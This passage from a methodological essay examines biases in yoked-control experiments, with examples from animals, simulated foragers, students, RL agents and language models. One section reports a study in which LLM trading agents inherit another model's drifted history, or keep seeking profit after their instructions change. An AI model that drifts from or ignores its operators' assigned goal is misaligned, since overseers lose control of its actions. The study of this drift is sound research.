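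Willner's evidence was less conclusive. Headless cockroaches learned to lift a leg when they were shocked with it in salt water, and to lower it when they were shocked with it out of the water. This suggests that they were doing more than reacting to the shocks. However, they did better at lowering the leg when each shock was longer, and longer shocks pushed the leg down by reflex. The gap between trained and yoked animals was 19.1 seconds per minute with short shocks and 30.1 with long ones. Willner left open the possibility that a reactive model could explain the results.

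The most direct test of Church's argument, *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974), supported it. In an earlier study, people in one group could prevent a puff of air to the eye by blinking in time, and each person's yoked partner received a puff whenever that person did. The group with control learned to blink more. Cormier studied the same kind of learning in 228 rabbits, using shocks. The arrangements included matching rabbits before pairing them, swapping roles within a pair, and yoking a rabbit to its own record. Cormier concluded that bias caused the difference between avoidance and yoked rabbits, and suggested that it might also explain the results of other yoked experiments.

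This bias can hardly explain Seligman and Maier's results with dogs. The shocks slowed the dogs with a working panel by only about one second, and the yoked dogs by about 22. Both groups received an average of 226 seconds of shock. If control had no effect and each dog's delay was proportional to the total shock it received, the dogs most affected by shock in the group with control would have needed to receive only about a twentieth of that average, or 11 seconds over 64 shocks. They would have had to press the panel within about 0.2 seconds of the start of each shock, beginning with the first.

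Church's bias is real, and its size depends on the experiment, so anyone planning a yoked experiment with populations needs to know how large it could be.

### The bias as a covariance

Let *x* be the size of the change in an environment, measured for example as the number of meals in a lifetime at which syrup is available. Let *k* be a population's susceptibility, which in this case is the energy its foragers lose per such meal. Foragers that always choose syrup over fruit lose 5 units each time, and foragers that always choose fruit lose none. Leaving out the drift that a population would show anyway,

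*D* = *kx*.

Assume that causing the change has no effect of its own. An author population's drift is its own *k* multiplied by its own *x*. Its yoked partner's drift is the partner's *k* multiplied by the author population's *x*, and under random pairing these two numbers are unrelated. The averages are therefore:

mean author drift = mean of (*k* × *x*)

mean yoked drift = (mean of *k*) × (mean of *x*)

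The first minus the second is the covariance of *k* and *x*, written Cov(*k*, *x*). It is positive if more susceptible populations tend to make larger changes, and negative if they tend to make smaller ones.

Suppose that half the populations have *k* = 1 and create shifts of 10, while the other half have *k* = 0 and create shifts of 2. Random pairing makes the following four pairs equally common:

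| Author's *k* | Partner's *k* | Shift (*x*) | Author drift | Yoked drift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **6** | **5** | **3** | **2** |

Author populations drift by 5 and their partners by 3, although it makes no difference to any population who caused its shift.

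The covariance is probably positive for the foragers, because a taste for sweetness leads them both to keep making syrup and to live on it. But foragers that experiment a lot might invent many recipes and also learn quickly which ones to avoid. The covariance would then be negative, and the author populations would seem to benefit from having made their own environment. This bias could hide any harm from causing the change.

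### Why random assignment and larger samples don't help

In this example, random assignment gives both groups an average *k* of 0.5, and the average *x* is the same because partners share a recording. But the author populations create their shifts after the assignment, so random assignment can't stop the size of each shift from depending on the *k* of the population that created it. In the yoked group, the size of a shift doesn't depend on the *k* of the population that receives it.

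Running more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias. The differences in the table have a standard deviation of about 4.7. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about 1.1 to 2.9, and with 10,000 pairs it would run from about 1.9 to 2.1. The experimenter would wrongly become very confident that causing a shift increases drift.

Giving each author population several randomly chosen partners has the same limitation, because the partners' average drift is still 3. Yoking every partner to the average of all the recordings, much as Seligman and Maier set the length of their yoked dogs' shocks, doesn't help either. Each partner would face a shift of 6, and with an average *k* of 0.5, the partners would again drift by 3 on average.

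### Matching on susceptibility

An experimenter could measure each population's susceptibility and pair only populations with the same value. If the measurements were perfect, the partners' average drift would rise to 5 and the bias would disappear.

Real measurements contain errors, and Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, showed that matching on an unreliable measure systematically undercorrects. Suppose a test misclassifies one population in ten. An author population with *k* = 1 then has a partner with *k* = 1 in only 82% of cases, and an author population with *k* = 0 has a partner with *k* = 1 in 18%. The partners drift by 4.28 on average, so the bias falls from 2 to 0.72.

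In general, matching leaves (1 − *r*) × Cov(*k*, *x*), where *r* is the reliability of the measure, the share of its variance that comes from real differences. In this example *r* is 0.64. If the experimenter knows *r* and also runs some randomly paired populations, it is possible to correct for the remaining bias:

effect of causing the shift = (matched difference − (1 − *r*) × random difference) / *r*

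With the numbers above, this is (0.72 − 0.36 × 2) / 0.64, which is correctly zero.

Pairs also have to be matched on a measure that reflects susceptibility. In *Slow Breathing Can Be Operantly Conditioned in the Rat*, rats could turn off a flashing light by breathing slowly, and their yoked littermates received the same light. The researchers excluded pairs whose breathing rates differed by more than 20 breaths a minute before training. This made the starting rates within each pair similar, but two rats that breathe at the same rate in the dark may react quite differently to a flashing light.

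An experimenter could also adjust the treatment, as Grau and colleagues did to equalise their rats' first responses. For example, the syrup could be made less sweet for the foragers that like it most. But the author and yoked populations would then live in different environments, which the replay is meant to prevent.

### Swapping roles and self-yoking

Another remedy is to swap roles within each pair, as with the two author runs from one fork, so that A and B each also receive the other's recording. The two groups then contain the same populations, so their average susceptibility is equal.

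The covariance remains, however. For any pair, the average author drift minus the average yoked drift is

½ × (*k*A − *k*B) × (*x*A − *x*B).

If A has *k* = 1 and a shift of 10, and B has *k* = 0 and a shift of 2, the result is 4. When both populations are of the same kind, the result is 0. Half of all pairs are mixed, so the average is 2, the same as with random pairing. Swapping roles removes chance differences in group composition, but each population still undergoes its own shift as an author and another population's shift as a partner.

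Self-yoking avoids this bias by replaying a subject's own record to it. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, used this method with mice that pressed levers for food. For five minutes, every eighth press on one lever also delivered a shock. The researchers then replaced that lever with another for five minutes, and the mouse received the same number of shocks at the same times, regardless of what it pressed. They alternated the levers for 40 minutes. The mice came to avoid the lever whose presses caused the shocks, so shock exposure alone could not explain the avoidance.

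Here *k* and *x* belong to the same mouse in both conditions. But the replay always comes after the original shocks, which may have made the mouse more or less sensitive to shock. Ideally, the same mouse would enter both conditions with no earlier exposure.

### Copying the author population

In a simulation, the experimenter can copy the author population at the fork, before it has changed anything, so that the copy has the same *k* and receives the same *x*. In the example, author populations with *k* = 1 drift by 10 and so do their copies, while the others and their copies don't drift at all. Authors and copies both drift by 5 on average, and the difference is zero in every pair.

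Schulz makes the same argument for pairs of language models, noting that testing more pairs can't remove Church's bias but copying does. Copying doesn't require measuring susceptibility, so it avoids error from measuring it. It also works if drift is not proportional to the size of the shift, because the copy starts with the same response to every environment. Church's conclusion that modifications could not fix the design was reasonable for animals, since even littermates differ, but copying a subject eliminates differences that exist before the fork.

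Experimenters can also use copies to measure the bias. In this example, unrelated populations that receive the same recordings drift by 3 on average, compared with 5 for the copies. The difference of 2 is Cov(*k*, *x*).

### What remains of Church's objection

Populations can still become more or less susceptible after the fork. Because re-seeded clones have new random draws, they may develop different tastes from the author populations they came from. Suppose one population in ten switches from *k* = 1 to *k* = 0 or the reverse soon after the fork, and its new value determines the shift it creates. Clones switch equally often, but independently. The author populations still drift by 5 on average and the clones by 4.28. The difference of 0.72 equals the bias left by a test that misclassifies one population in ten, because in both cases the partner's susceptibility is an imperfect match for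 the author population's.

Copying removes 1.28 of the total covariance of 2, the part that comes from differences at the fork. The remaining 0.72 comes from differences that arise later.

Random variation within a subject can also cause bias, and Church included it in his list of causes. Schulz holds that random draws, unlike individual differences, do not systematically favour either copy. This is true of draws that simply raise or lower a copy's performance, since each copy is equally likely to be lucky. With the falling legs, however, only one leg's luck decides when the shocks come, even though both have the same luck on average. Similarly, an author population's random draws affect both its tastes and its environment, while a clone's affect only its tastes. The clone may also fall out of step with the recording.

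The remaining difference is a bias if the experiment tests whether causing a change has an effect of its own, but not if it tests whether populations make environments that suit their tastes.

### A test for the bias

An experimenter can check whether susceptible populations make larger shifts by measuring susceptibility separately, on a standard shift that is identical for every population:

1. Make several copies of each author population at the fork and give them different random draws.
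2. Offer syrup to half of the copies at the same meals and in the same generations, and keep the other half in the wild environment. Ignore any recipes that the copies invent.
3. Subtract the average drift of the second half from that of the first, and divide by the size of the standard shift. The result is the population's *k*.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the size of the shift each author population created, *x*, from its *k*.

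The slope of this line multiplied by the variance of *k* equals Cov(*k*, *x*). In the example, *x* rises from 2 to 10 as *k* rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 8. The variance of *k* is 0.25, so the bias under random pairing is 8 × 0.25 = 2. Random errors in measuring *k* flatten the line but increase the measured variance by the same factor, so the product is still correct on average.

Calculating *k* by dividing each author population's drift by the shift it created would be a mistake, even though it would save computing time. If the experimenter overestimated a shift, that population's *x* would be too high and its *k* too low. Such errors could produce a downward slope of *k* against *x* even if susceptibility and shift size were unrelated.

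Testing copies made at the fork detects only the differences that exist by then. In the two-taste example, this test would find no differences in *k*, because the tastes diverge later. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test on copies made after the tastes have settled but before the first recipe appears. At that point, half the populations have *k* = 5 and will eat 95 meals with syrup available, and the other half have *k* = 0 and will never invent it. The slope of meals with syrup available against *k* is 19, and the variance of *k* is 6.25. Their product, 118.75, is the entire difference between the author populations and their clones.

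## Bias when the replayed environment does not respond

Copying the author population at the fork gives both populations the same susceptibility, but only the author population's menus respond to its behaviour, while the yoked population's menus follow the recording. The yoked population therefore loses both authorship of the change and an environment that responds to its actions. A difference in drift could come from losing either one.

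An environment can respond to a population that did not create its history. For example, a population might take over a world that another population built and then be free to alter it. In the yoked control that Wu and Xiao used for their communicating agents, each agent instead received its own symbols from another episode, which could not respond to its current behavior. The two networks in a pair swapped positions at random between episodes, so the software had to track which network had sent each symbol. Replaying the symbols by position would have mixed the two agents' dialects.

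| | The world responds | The world does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own history | Author population | Wu and Xiao's yoked echo |
| Another's history | A population that takes over another's world | Yoked population |

An author-yoked comparison changes both the row and the column.

### How a world comes to fit its population

Suppose that foragers pick fruit from tall trees, and that each population settles on a usual picking height, *z*. Heights are in metres above or below the average for all populations, and *v* is the variance of *z*. Branches grow back thicker where foragers pick, so the fruit moves towards the foragers. If *e* is the height at which most of the fruit grows, then

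*e* = *bz*,

where *b* measures how far the environment follows behaviour. With *b* = 0.5, a population that picks one metre above the average ends up with fruit half a metre above it. The gap between foragers and fruit is *z* − *e*. Foragers lose energy whether they pick too high or too low, so let drift be the square of this gap.

An author population's gap is *z* − *bz*, or (1 − *b*)*z*. Its yoked partner picks at some other height, *z*′, which has the same average and variance but is unrelated to *z*. The partner's gap is *z*′ − *bz*. The average gap is the same in both groups, but the average squared gap is not:

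author mean squared gap = (1 − *b*)²*v*

yoked mean squared gap = (1 + *b*²)*v*

The yoked figure is larger by 2*bv*. If the average height isn't zero, both figures rise by the same amount, so the difference is unchanged.

Suppose half the populations pick at +1 and half at −1, so *v* = 1. The table shows the pairs in which the author population picks at +1. The other pairs are mirror images.

| *b* | Partner picks at | Fruit grows at | Author's squared gap | Partner's squared gap |
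|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

With *b* = 0.5, author populations average 0.25 and yoked populations average 1.25. With *b* = −0.5, author populations average 2.25 and yoked populations still average 1.25. A negative *b* would mean that foragers strip the branches they use, which leaves most of the fruit where they don't look, so an unrelated population does better in their world than they do.

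Every population here loses the same energy for the same gap. So unlike the covariance bias, this difference arises even when all populations are equally susceptible, and matching on susceptibility won't remove it.

Re-seeded clones reduce this bias because they inherit some of their habits from the same ancestors as the author population. If the correlation between the clone's height and the author's is *ρ*, the difference is 2*bv*(1 − *ρ*), which is zero for an exact replay (*ρ* = 1). Learning can reduce the difference further, since yoked foragers can move towards the fruit. The formula applies to populations whose habits have already settled.

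### When the match is the treatment

Researchers who study adaptive teaching are looking for the effect of the fit between learner and environment. A program that adjusts its help to each student might work because the help fits or just because there is help. To find out which, researchers pair each student with a yoked student, who gets the same help at the same points whether or not it fits.

*Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* (Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2024) used this design with medical students who treated virtual patients in a game. The next scenario included a detailed checklist if the student had worked in a less orderly way than before, and instructions for using each tool if the student had misused one. The trial had 32 complete pairs, and each student played six scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly in performance,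 mental effort or later tests.

The yoked students often received suitable help by accident, because in 64.9% of their scenarios the program would have chosen the same help for them as for their partners. Faber and colleagues therefore compared the yoked students' scenarios with one another. Students finished about 91 seconds sooner when the checklist was suitable and about 37 seconds sooner when the tool instructions were suitable, although the second figure is very uncertain.

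Even if both figures are right, the trial could hardly have detected the benefit. The checklist setting was wrong for yoked students in only 12% of scenarios and the instruction setting in 26%, so the adaptive group should have been only about 20 seconds faster on average. The standard error of that comparison was 28 seconds. (The adaptive group was actually 53 seconds slower, which was not quite significant.)

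Part of the problem was that the researchers had paired students with similar experience of emergency care. This made *ρ* high, so there was little mismatch to measure. The researchers suggest recruiting a wider range of students and not matching them on experience, or adding one group with no help and another with random help. The first suggestion is the opposite of the advice for removing Church's bias, which is to make partners as alike as possible.

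In other studies, the mismatch is unwanted. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied whether children learn more by making predictions than by watching someone else make them. They point out that a yoked child who sees a prediction they would never have made may be confused or frustrated, and may learn less for that reason alone. Ideally, each yoked child would watch the predictions they would have made themselves.

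They came close to this with 95 children aged five to seven, who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. They first tested each yoked child's beliefs, then showed the child the predictions of a fictitious other child. These predictions came from a statistical model that started with similar beliefs and learned optimally from evidence. To keep this practical, they used six ready-made sets of predictions, which agreed with a model fitted to the individual child 94.6% of the time.

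Children who made their own predictions still did better, scoring 91% versus 81% on a test of the same material and 75% versus 67% on new problems. Both differences were only modestly significant, in one-sided tests, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from their first test. If the advantage is real, a responsive environment can't explain it, because no child's predictions affected what happened. The children who made predictions also reported a greater sense of autonomy, which foragers could have only if the experimenter programmed it.

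Having control doesn't always help. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis compared people who chose which examples to see with yoked people who saw the same examples in the same order. The difference in performance depended on the structure of the problem. This makes sense if people choose examples to test their own guesses, since those examples may be of little use to someone with a different guess. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, some toddlers chose which objects to hear named, while others heard the names of objects that another toddler had chosen. The toddlers who didn't choose learned better.

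An experimenter with foragers can estimate the mismatch. The slope of *e* against *z* across author populations gives *b*, their variance gives *v*, and comparing them with their clones gives *ρ*. If the author-yoked difference is close to −2*bv*(1 − *ρ*), the fit between populations and their worlds is enough to explain the difference. Like the covariance that remains among clones, the part of the difference due to this fit is a bias only if the question is whether causing a change has an effect of its own.

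### Learners that never act

Ostrovski and colleagues studied the extreme case of an unresponsive environment when they trained passive networks on other networks' Atari games. Another group had noticed in 2019 that such learners fail, but Ostrovski and colleagues were the first to study the causes broadly. They call the failure the tandem effect, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers.

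These networks learn by estimating how valuable each possible move is. If the active network overrates a move, it tends to play that move, scores badly and lowers its estimate. The passive network learns from the same data, but it may overrate a move that the active network rarely plays, and then the data contain almost nothing to correct it. When the passive network plays for itself, it chooses that move. The two networks gave similar values to the moves the active one usually made, but less similar values to the rest.

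Several experiments ruled out simpler explanations:

- Each network learns partly from its own estimates of future rewards, so errors might feed on themselves. When the passive network used the active network's estimates instead, it stopped overrating moves relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games.
- Training the passive network more on the same data made it worse, so a lack of training was not the cause.
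- Making the games themselves more random had little effect, because this adds no new choices of move to the data.
- Keeping a larger stock of past games mostly delayed the failure.

Letting the passive network play did help. In one experiment, it trained on a mixture of its own games and the active network's. The gap between the two networks shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data came from the passive network's own games, and disappeared when half did.

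*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a newer kind of learner, one that builds a model of its world and practises inside it. Across 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, the researchers compared an active agent with two that never acted during training. A "tandem" agent received the active agent's data in the original order, and a "passive" agent could draw on all of it from the start. Both generally did worse than the active agent, although the passive agent sometimes learned faster at first.

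In a simple maze, the trained active agent took a route through places that appeared often in the data, with a median of 650 visits. The median was 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. An agent that practises in a faulty model learns to exploit the model's faults. The active agent then goes to the places where its model's predictions are too favourable, and the data it collects there correct the model. The other two keep practising on the same faults and end up in places where their models have little data. Giving them the active agent's model did not fully solve the problem, so their strategies also contributed to it.

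Agents could match the active agent's performance by collecting new data equal to about 6% of the recorded data, if they collected it when their models were doing badly. Recordings of an agent exploring also helped, but recordings of experts alone did not lead to high performance. All the agents that never acted started from different random weights than the active agent, so this study can't show how much of the gap came from that difference. The forked networks of Ostrovski and colleagues are better evidence on that point because they failed despite starting as exact copies of the active network.

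These results are a strong reason not to replay whole experiences to a yoked population, but they are a weaker guide to what will happen when menus are replayed. A yoked forager chooses its own meals and gets the energy from them, so it can find out if it overrates syrup. It can't learn how its behaviour affects the recipes and the fruit supply.

Losing a responsive environment may matter even when both partners have done the same things. In Schulz's second experiment, two copies of a language model trained on identical answers, but only one copy's rewards depended on those answers. That copy later gained 8.67 points more on a new task than the other, whose random rewards pushed it in no consistent direction. Schulz leaves open whether the effect requires rewards that depend on the answers or just training that pushes consistently in one direction. The foragers might show no such effect,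 because their food gives consistent signals in both groups.

### Language models trained on their own text

A language model's own text may be better training material for it than text from another model. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They had several models write text without a prompt, and trained the small model on about 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) from each source.

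The small model's own text helped it most, especially with reasoning, mathematics and code. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series, came second. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model from another company, often made the small model worse.

To check whether Qwen's text was simply better, the researchers trained the LLaMA model on the small Qwen model's text. On the tests where LLaMA's own text had helped it, Qwen's text did no better, and on two of them it did worse. Each model was trained on both texts, as in the swapped comparison between author populations A and B, so the general quality of either text can't explain why each model did better with its own. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, since LLaMA gained little from any text.

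The small model's uncertainty did not explain the ranking either. At one setting, its own text and LLaMA's were almost equally predictable to it, with average scores of 9.10 and 9.01, but of the two, only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that models related to the learner produce text whose structure suits what it has already learned, but they did not measure this directly.

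Two other studies support this. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B to prefer better answers over worse ones. The model improved in 10 of 14 settings when the examples were its own answers. When they came from another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. Aya-3B is smaller, so lower-quality answers could also explain the difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning forget less of what they could already do than models trained on fixed examples, mainly because reinforcement learning uses the model's own current output.

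In all three studies, the model learns from text it is given and does not act in an environment. The studies still make a positive *b* plausible for groups of language-model agents that learn from a shared archive. An archive of a population's own notes will probably suit that population better than it suits any other, and a yoked population may do badly for that reason alone.

### Agents that take over another's history

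Language-model agents can also inherit a history without any training, simply by reading it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this with a simulated stock trader. Its instructions are to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions, while messages from stakeholders press it to do the opposite. Their drift score is

drift score = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*,

where *A* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that work against it, and *T* the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is just the share of money in the wrong stocks. An agent with three-quarters in the right stocks and a quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent with half its money in the right stocks and half left in cash also scores 0.25. The score uses the current portfolio, so an agent can return to zero after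 a lapse.

This is easier to compute than the shortfall from the best possible result, but less exact. An agent that makes a profit on the second-best stock scores zero, although it could have earned more by buying the best one.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted over 30 steps. The newer models barely drifted when they started from scratch. The researchers then gave newer models the full record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue for ten more steps, with ten random seeds per experiment. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but pursued it incompletely. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal.

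A newcomer inherits the portfolio as well as the messages, so its drift score stays high until it sells what GPT-4o-mini bought. In a related experiment, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. GPT-5-mini struggled to return to the goal until the instructions explicitly mentioned reallocating earlier investments. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect doubt about whether to sell rather than a change of goal.

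Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own earlier messages. They reasoned that a model might recognise and favour its own output, which would make its own history harder to abandon. Each model spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then edited the goal in its original instructions to minimising emissions and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched immediately.

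The standard Gemini 2.5 Flash followed another model's drifted history but readily abandoned its own. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that another model's history influences it more than its own does. In the first test, the goal stays the same and the history shows an agent failing to pursue it. In the second, the goal changes and the history shows an agent correctly pursuing the old one. The first history is also twice as long.

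For several reasons, neither test is a full yoked comparison:

- Once a model takes over, its trades change the portfolio, so the world responds to it.
- No copy of the model that wrote a history receives that history with new random draws.
- In the main takeover test, every model inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run. The seeds vary what happens around the agent, but they can't show whether another drifted history would have had the same effect.
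- Each run has one agent, with no selection and no later generations.

The effect also depended on the task. When the agents had to put insured patients first in a hospital queue, nearly all of them recovered from GPT-4o-mini's history. This experiment used five seeds. All of these models are more than a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

Any such experiment has a problem if a model can recognise that the history it is given is not its own. Suppose one model continues from its own notes and a second model continues from the same notes. The second may treat the notes as someone else's mistakes and correct them, or as evidence of what its users want and follow them. Either reaction would change its drift, even if who caused the change in the environment had no effect. Models can also misjudge their own past. After the researchers edited its instructions, one Claude run wrote that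 it had been doing the opposite of its mandate, although it had followed the instructions it had at the time.

### Letting the world respond a little

One remedy is to let the yoked population influence part of its environment. Let *λ* be the share of the environment's response that follows the yoked population, with the rest following the recording. The fruit then grows at *b* × (*λz*′ + (1 − *λ*)*z*), and for unrelated partners

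yoked mean squared gap = ((1 − *bλ*)² + *b*²(1 − *λ*)²)*v*.

With *b* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, the values are:

| Share that responds (*λ*) | Yoked mean squared gap | Excess over the author's 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Running several values of *λ* can help identify the cause of a difference. Mismatch should fade gradually, with more than a third of it left when half the environment responds. The Atari gap closed much faster, with the passive networks catching up completely once half their data was their own. If the yoked foragers' extra drift mostly disappears at *λ* = 0.2, it probably arose because they could not learn from their own effects on the world. Schulz proposes a similar test for language models, in which a growing share of rewards would go to random answers.

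The timing of the responsive periods may matter too. MacDonald and Frank found that people learned a concept better if they received examples before choosing their own than if they chose first. An experimenter should therefore spread the responsive periods evenly across the run.

The disadvantage of partial responsiveness is that the partners no longer receive the same environment. With unrelated partners and *λ* = 0.5, the variance of *e* is half what the author populations experienced, because two unrelated influences partly cancel out. Partial responsiveness is therefore best used in addition to the full replay.

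### Measuring everyone in the same place

The shared test environment removes the mismatch from the measurement. If every population faces fruit at the same fixed height, the formula gives the same average squared gap for both groups, because their heights have the same average and variance. A difference that appears under the recording but not in the shared test comes from how well the populations fit their environments. If the difference also appears in the shared test, the populations' histories have changed their behaviour.

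The Atari results pass this stricter test. Ostrovski and colleagues had each network play the game on its own after every round of training, under the same rules, so the gap reflects what the networks had learned. The foragers should not be tested in a world made by one of the author populations, because that would favour the population that made it.

### Populations that die out

An environment that doesn't respond can also cause a population to die out. The foragers in the basic experiment can't die out, but populations in more open simulations can, as the recorded parasites in the Avida replays often did.

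Leaving out the pairs in which a population died can hide the whole effect. In the example with *b* = 0.5, suppose a population dies out if its squared gap exceeds 2. Half the yoked populations have a squared gap of 2.25 and die. The survivors all have 0.25, the same as the author populations, so the experimenter would find no difference. With *b* = −0.5, every author population would die, leaving no complete recordings.

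The experimenter should set the rules before the first run:

1. Keep every pair in the main comparison, whichever population dies.
2. Give a dead population the worst possible score. It gathers no energy, so its drift is 100% of the highest possible amount.
3. If an author population dies, stop the replay at the same generation and compare the partners up to that point. Don't replace it with an author population that survived.
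4. Report how many populations died in each group, along with a second analysis that uses each pair's last generation with both populations alive.

The second analysis matters because a score of 100% can let a few chance deaths dominate the average. The experimenter could also add new foragers to a failing population, but would have to use the same rule in both groups, and the newcomers would bring tastes from a different history.

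### Removing signs of authorship

For language-model agents, the experimenter can also make histories harder to recognise by putting trades, prices and messages in a plain table, without the agent's reasoning or turns of phrase. If the reasoning is needed, a third model can rewrite it in a neutral style. The model that wrote the history must continue from the same rewritten record as its partners. Otherwise, only the partners would face unfamiliar text.

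Rewriting can remove useful information, so the experimenter should test the effect of rewriting alone. One way is to cross content with style, giving each model its own history and another model's history, each written once in the model's own style and once in the other model's. If drift depends on the style and not the content, recognition is probably responsible.

Asking the models which histories they wrote also helps, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the signs are gone. Matching how predictable the histories are isn't enough either. In the experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, two sets of text that were almost equally predictable to the same model had opposite effects on it. The safest partner is therefore a copy of the author model with new random draws, because the copy and the author are equally familiar with the author's style.

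## How many populations the test needs

In the two-taste example, the author population drifts 475 units more than its re-seeded clone in a quarter of pairs, and the two drift equally in the rest, so the average difference is 118.75 units. An experimenter who ran only five pairs would have almost a one-in-four chance of finding no difference.

Chance can also make identically treated groups appear to differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm on one simulated movement task, identical except for their random seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average performance. The difference was highly significant on a standard test (*p* = 0.0016).

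### What counts as one observation

The independent unit in this test is an author trajectory, meaning the whole history of one author population, together with its yoked partners. A population may contain hundreds of foragers, but they are not independent observations. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give three conditions for a genuine replicate. The experimenter must assign it to a group independently of the others and treat it independently, and it must not influence the others. Foragers in the same population fail all three because the experimenter copies whole populations, one recording supplies everyone's menus, and the foragers compete to become parents. Several partners of one author still belong to one unit because they all received the same recording.

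Biologists often count the wrong unit when they work out their sample size. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 animal experiments in which researchers treated the parents and then measured the offspring. Only 22% counted the right unit, 46% inflated their sample size, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

The cost of the mistake depends on how alike the members of a group are. In a guide to sample sizes for education research, where students come in classes, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, use the standard formula. If each population has *m* agents, and *r* is the correlation between agents in the same population, then

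design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent agents that would carry the same information. With 100 agents per population and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 1,000 agents in ten populations have an effective sample size of about 92. Increasing each population to 10,000 agents would raise this only to slightly less than 100, while adding ten more populations of 100 would raise it to about 183. Foragers with recent common ancestors may be much more alike than *r* = 0.1 implies. If *r* is 0.5, the effective sample size of the original 1,000 agents is only about 20.

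The experimenter can avoid having to estimate *r* by averaging drift within each population and analysing that single number, as Lazic and colleagues recommend.

Starting populations need replication too. If every author run forks from the same ancestral population, more runs will show more precisely what happens to that ancestor's descendants, but not what happens to foragers in general. Zaman and colleagues first compared coevolving hosts with hosts without parasites, starting from a host that could perform only NOT. They repeated the comparison starting from a host that could perform EQU, and coevolution again led to greater complexity. They did not report replay runs from this second starting point.

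Evolving a separate starting population for each author run is safest. If the experimenter forks several author runs from each starting population, those runs form a cluster, and the design effect applies to them too. The swapped comparison, in which two author runs from one fork also receive each other's recordings, gives one observation, not two.

### Sample size for pairs

Let σ be the standard deviation of drift across populations and Δ the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect. For two unrelated groups, the number of populations needed in each is

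*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ² / Δ².

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. The square of their sum is about 7.85. If Δ is half a standard deviation, each group needs about 63 populations.

In a paired experiment, the relevant spread is that of the differences within pairs. If *ρ* is now the correlation between partners' drift, the variance of these differences is 2σ²(1 − *ρ*), and the number of pairs is

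*n* = 2(1 − *ρ*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ² / Δ².

| Correlation between partners (*ρ*) | Pairs needed to detect half a standard deviation | After the small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 15 |

The correction is needed because the experimenter has to estimate the spread from the same few pairs. It adds about two pairs in each case, which matters most when there are only 13.

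Partners' drift is correlated because they share a starting state and a recording. A recording full of syrup tends to raise drift in both partners, and one without syrup keeps it low in both. But if all the author populations start similar and make nearly the same world, the correlation will be close to zero even though the partners are well matched.

Small differences take many more pairs to detect, because halving Δ quadruples the number needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the unpaired formula to its own runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per group, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, although many published gains are about 2 points.

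In the two-taste example, the difference of 118.75 is half the standard deviation across author populations (237.5). The differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 206, so the calculation gives 24 pairs. However, it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, but here every difference is either 475 or zero. An experimenter might prefer a test that flips the signs of the differences at random and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. With this test, at least six pairs must differ for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment needs 31 pairs for an 80% chance of at least six pairs differing.

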